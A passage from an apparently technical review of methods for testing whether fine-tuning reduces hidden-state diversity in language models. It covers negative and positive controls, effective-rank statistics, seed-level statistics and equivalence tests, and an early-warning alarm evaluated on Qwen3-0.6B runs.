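Each check tests only one or two explanations for a fall in diversity, so testing claims A, B and C takes several checks on models that start from the same checkpoint. Liu and colleagues don't say in what order to run their four checks or how to combine the results. The procedure below is a reconstruction that tests for measurement faults before any training.

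1. Choose the layer, statistic and normalisation, and save the exact tokens and masks of each probe corpus: a fixed mixture, target-domain text, and text from a domain that no arm will train on. Write down how large a fall would matter.
2. Deliberately remove some directions from the base model's hidden states, and confirm that the statistic registers the loss.
3. Put an exact no-op adapter through the whole pipeline. If any number moves by more than rounding error, find the fault before training anything.
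4. From one checkpoint and one list of random seeds, train the real adapter, a placebo, an adapter on general instruction data, and the replay arms. Then build random adapters that move the hidden states as far as the real one did.
5. Measure every arm on every corpus, and train probe classifiers on true and shuffled labels.
6. Train a copy of every arm, including the no-op, on the future task with the same budget, and record the score before and after.
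7. Test claim A first, then B, then C, since without a fall there is nothing for B or C to explain.

Using the same budget in step 6 does not require using the same learning rate. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by about 2 percentage points on one of their two models. The lead disappeared when they chose both rates by the same search. Similarly, a checkpoint could seem less plastic only because the chosen learning rate suits it poorly.

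The table lists results that would count against each claim. A dash means that the check has little direct bearing on it.

| Check | Against claim A (diversity fell) | Against claim B (content caused it) | Against claim C (it harms later learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact no-op | The count falls although the model is unchanged | – | The future-task score also drops, so the scoring has a fault |
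| Several probe corpora | The fall disappears once the researcher subtracts domain means | – | The count predicts later learning on only one corpus |
| Random adapter | – | The count falls as far as after real training | The count falls, but later learning does not suffer |
| Placebo adapter | – | The count falls as far as after real training | The count falls, but later learning does not suffer |
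| Unrelated replay | – | Changing the content leaves the fall unchanged | Replay restores the count but not later learning |
| Shuffled labels | In the base model, true labels score no better than shuffled ones, so there was no measured information to lose | – | – |

Any of these results would weaken a claim without disproving it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing whether a model's explanations of itself reflect its real workings, proposes that passing a control is necessary but not sufficient to establish a claim, and that failing one shows only that the claim is "not established".

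*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) reports mixed results from a set of controls. A pretrained model that detects seizures in brain recordings had an AUROC of .793, compared with .691 for the same model with random weights, so pretraining seemed to help. But the pretrained model's lead over a strong conventional method was 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 11.2, which includes zero. None of the tasks in the paper met all four of Zare's conditions for crediting an advantage to the pretrained model.

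### Positive controls

If effective rank stays at 300 after fine-tuning, the hidden states may have kept their diversity, or the measurement may have missed a loss. A positive control is a loss that the researcher causes on purpose to see whether the measurement detects it. The simplest method is to project out chosen directions. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, replace each hidden state with

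$$h_i'=\bar h+(I-UU^\top)(h_i-\bar h).$$

When $U$ contains eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, removing those directions sets their eigenvalues to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the researcher can calculate the correct result in advance. For example, removing 30 of 300 directions with equal variance should lower both effective rank and the participation ratio to exactly 270.

Real directions are unequal, and some statistics hardly register the loss of weak ones. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 1 in 100 directions and 0.01 in another 200:

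| Statistic | Before | After removing the 200 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 104.0 | 100 |
| Effective rank | 111.6 | 100 |
| RankMe, centred version | 176.1 | 100 |

Two thirds of the directions are gone, but the participation ratio has fallen by only 4%. If the ratio usually varied by 8% between random seeds, a study using it would probably report no collapse.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) ran a similar test on CKA, the preprint's measure of similarity to the base model. It deleted directions from the hidden states, starting with the smallest, and compared the change in CKA with the difference between networks trained from different random seeds. The change exceeded that difference only after almost all the directions had been deleted. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on image-recognition networks and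 put CKA's average detection threshold at 99% of directions deleted, compared with 90.25% and 96% for two other measures. The preprint's fall in CKA from 1.00 to .72 therefore probably reflects changes in the largest directions. A stable CKA would reveal little about whether the smaller ones had changed.

Projecting saved hidden states tests only the final calculation. To test the rest of the pipeline, the researcher can put the projection inside the model and let the later layers run on the altered states. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) planted signals in a real model in this way. It measured how fast a behavioural loss grows along different directions and found an exponent of 2 for all of them. To check this result, it planted one direction along which the loss grew as the fourth power and one ordinary direction. The estimator returned 4.00 for the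 first and 2.00 for the second, so the uniform result was unlikely to come from an estimator that always returned 2.

A positive control can fail to cause the damage it is meant to plant. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) removed directions that should have mattered most for predicting particular concepts, then checked whether its test detected the damage. The detection rate was 100% at one layer of Pythia-160m but 7% at one layer of Pythia-410m. At the Pythia-410m layer, the removal had harmed predictions of the chosen concept less than other predictions in 93% of cases. The planted damage had mostly failed to occur, so the low detection rate was not a fair test of the method. In a study of collapse, later layers might similarly restore some of the variance that the researcher removed earlier, so it's worth confirming the loss at the layer being measured.

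The positive controls should include a model whose representations barely vary between inputs, because effective rank can still be high in that case. *SADL* reports a median effective rank of 69.4 for a group of fully collapsed models and 52.7 for healthy ones. In the collapsed models, less than a millionth of the representations' energy (their average squared size) varied between inputs, so the effective rank reflected numerical noise. Reporting the total variance as a share of that energy would reveal the collapse.

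The planted loss should be about as small as the smallest fall that would matter, because detecting a large planted loss doesn't show that the study could detect a small real one. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) found no effect in an analysis of individual people's physiological responses. Its positive controls passed, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends stating the minimum detectable effect whenever a study reports no effect.

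### An invented example

Suppose that the base model has an effective rank of 300 and the arms finish as follows:

| Arm | Average effective rank | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact no-op | 300 | 0 |
| Random adapter | 295 | 5 |
| Placebo adapter | 240 | 60 |
| Real training | 220 | 80 |

Each arm has three seeds except the no-op, which is the same model every time, and the standard deviation between seeds is 8. The no-op result shows no sign of a fault in the procedure. The fall of 80 after real training has a 95% interval of about 60 to 100, so claim A looks sound if the metric has also passed its positive controls. The random adapter result suggests that a disturbance of the same size is not enough to cause the fall.

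Claim B depends mainly on the placebo. Of the fall of 80, 60 also occurs when the useful pairing in the data is broken. The 95% interval for the remaining difference is

$$20\pm 2.78\times 8\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac13}\approx 20\pm 18,$$

or about 2 to 38, where 2.78 is the multiplier for two groups of three. The correct pairing probably adds to the fall, but the addition could be negligible or almost half of the total.

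The subtraction supports attributing 75% of the fall to training in general and 25% to content only if the placebo included every effect of training except content and added none of its own. But learning from meaningless labels might itself narrow the hidden states. If that caused 30 of the placebo's fall of 60, a control without this effect would have fallen by only 30, leaving 50 for content. If the placebo used mathematical text, the difference of 20 also leaves out the effect of the subject matter.

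The causes may also overlap. Suppose general training alone would lower effective rank by 60, content alone would also lower it by 60, and the two together lower it by only 80 because they narrow some of the same directions. Subtracting the effect of either cause from the total leaves 20 for the other. Either cause alone would produce the remaining 40, so an experiment cannot divide it between them without a further assumption.

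Subtracting the placebo's effect is easier to interpret when the placebo does nothing. Alderete and colleagues found that training a LoRA model to write a reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points, while a content-free sentence of the same length added nothing, so the extra length evidently didn't explain the gain. In the invented example, the placebo has a large effect that still needs explaining.

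To test claim C, the researcher would compare scores on future tasks. If the placebo arm learned the new task as well as the no-op arm, a fall of 60 would not be enough to make later learning harder.

### Seeds, pairs and equivalence

The interval of 2 to 38 is based on one observation per training run. Wang does the same, because successive checkpoints in a run resemble one another. Treating ten checkpoints from each run as independent would give 30 observations per arm and narrow the interval to about 16 to 24 without any new training runs. Similarly, adding texts to the probe corpus makes the measurement of each model more precise but provides no information about how another seed would have turned out.

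Using the same seeds in both arms allows a paired comparison. A real adapter and a placebo with the same seed can start from the same random weights and train on batches in the same order, so the researcher can subtract one result from the other within each pair. Pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired results exceeds about .58, because three pairs give a poorer estimate of the spread than two separate groups of three. With a correlation of .8, the interval for the difference of 20 narrows to about 7 to 33, but with no correlation it widens to between −8 and 48. The researcher should therefore choose the analysis before seeing the results.

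The random adapter's fall of 5 is not statistically significant, but random adapters may still have an effect. A researcher can use an equivalence test to check whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The researcher fixes a margin in advance and declares equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of 10 in either direction, the random adapter's result is inconclusive, because the interval for its fall runs from −8.5 to 18.5, beyond the upper margin. If the average and spread stayed the same, nine seeds would be just enough to establish equivalence.

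Alderete and colleagues set an equivalence margin of 2 points before any run and used 15 seeds per arm for the main test. At conventional learning rates, the 90% interval for full fine-tuning's lead ran from 1.17 to 2.95 points. The interval excluded zero but extended past the margin, so they called the equivalence test inconclusive. With tuned rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, and the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.75. This was within the margin, so they counted the two methods as equivalent.

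They also calculate the smallest difference that a comparison with $n$ seeds per arm would detect 80% of the time, using

$$(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. If the observed difference is smaller than this, they treat the result only as an upper limit, even when its interval excludes zero. For the invented example the formula gives 18, but it is too optimistic for very small samples, and an exact calculation gives about 25. The observed difference of 20 therefore falls short. Four seeds per arm would lower the threshold to about 19, while the preprint plans only three for its core runs.

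The margin for collapse is hard to choose. Ideally, it would be the smallest fall that makes later learning noticeably harder, but finding that value requires settling claim C. A margin based on the variation between seeds is a practical substitute, although a fall could exceed it and still be harmless.

### Testing an alarm on unseen runs

Wang tested whether these metrics could warn of damage during training. For each of three seeds, Wang trained Qwen3-0.6B normally for 300 steps, then trained copies of that checkpoint for another 600 steps. One copy continued normally. The others switched to the high learning rate or the eight repeated examples from Wang's earlier runs, or to mathematics problems at eight times the usual rate. Because every change began at step 300, Wang could measure how long detection took.

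The alarm checked five statistics every ten steps. It added up unusual movements in each direction and went off when any total passed a threshold. For each seed, Wang set the thresholds using only the normal runs of the other two seeds, so that the third normal run could be used to test for false alarms.

The alarm detected all three kinds of damage in every seed, within 10 to 60 steps. The direction of change also distinguished the repeated examples, which raised centred RankMe, from the other two kinds, which lowered at least one statistic first. An alarm that responded only to falling RankMe would have missed the repeated examples.

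However, the alarm gave almost no early warning. Wang compared it with a simple held-out loss rule, which also took its threshold from the other seeds' normal runs. The alarm came first in one of nine comparisons, by a single ten-step interval. It tied in two and came later in six.

It also gave false alarms in all three normal runs held back for testing, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, while the loss rule gave none. Centred RankMe varied more between normal runs than within them. It was about 814.2 in one run and 813 in the other two, with a typical variation of 0.5 within a run. Wang afterwards added a correction that subtracts each run's value at the starting checkpoint, which removed one of the three false alarms.

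The alarm detected all nine damaged runs but also raised three false alarms. Two of those came much later than any real detection, so the metrics seem to carry some information about damage. But two normal runs are too few to set a reliable threshold. The alarm combined ten one-sided tests, so an overall false-alarm rate of 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% for each test, and two runs can only show rates of 0%, 50% or 100%.

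### The paired rank-drop rule

The paired rule in *SADL*, which compares each run with a reference run of the same seed after the same number of epochs, is based on

$$\log\frac{\text{normalised effective rank of the run}}{\text{normalised effective rank of its reference}}.$$

The rule resamples the test trajectories and records a drop only if the upper end of the interval for this logarithm is below zero. The models learn to predict the results of actions in small control tasks, such as pushing a block, so the setting is very different from language-model fine-tuning.

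All ten seeds showed a drop when the models trained with a faster attention method and no protection against collapse, five did with a standard protective term, and none did with the paper's own method. The five drops are harder to interpret because resampling trajectories measures uncertainty about the test data, not about training. With enough test data, the rule could detect even a trivial difference, so about half of all pairs would show a "drop" if the two groups differed only by chance. The group with five drops and its reference group had almost identical average rank (.032 and .031) and task success. However, after a second epoch, a separate criterion classified five of the first group's ten runs as collapsed and none of the reference runs, so the faster method probably did some harm.

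For a fine-tuned language model, the reference could be a placebo run with the same seed, and the researcher would resample whole texts rather than single tokens. If the upper end of the interval had to be below $\log 0.9$ instead of zero, the rule would count only drops of more than 10%. The researcher should also apply the rule to pairs of placebo runs with different seeds, to see how often it detects a drop when the training content is the same.
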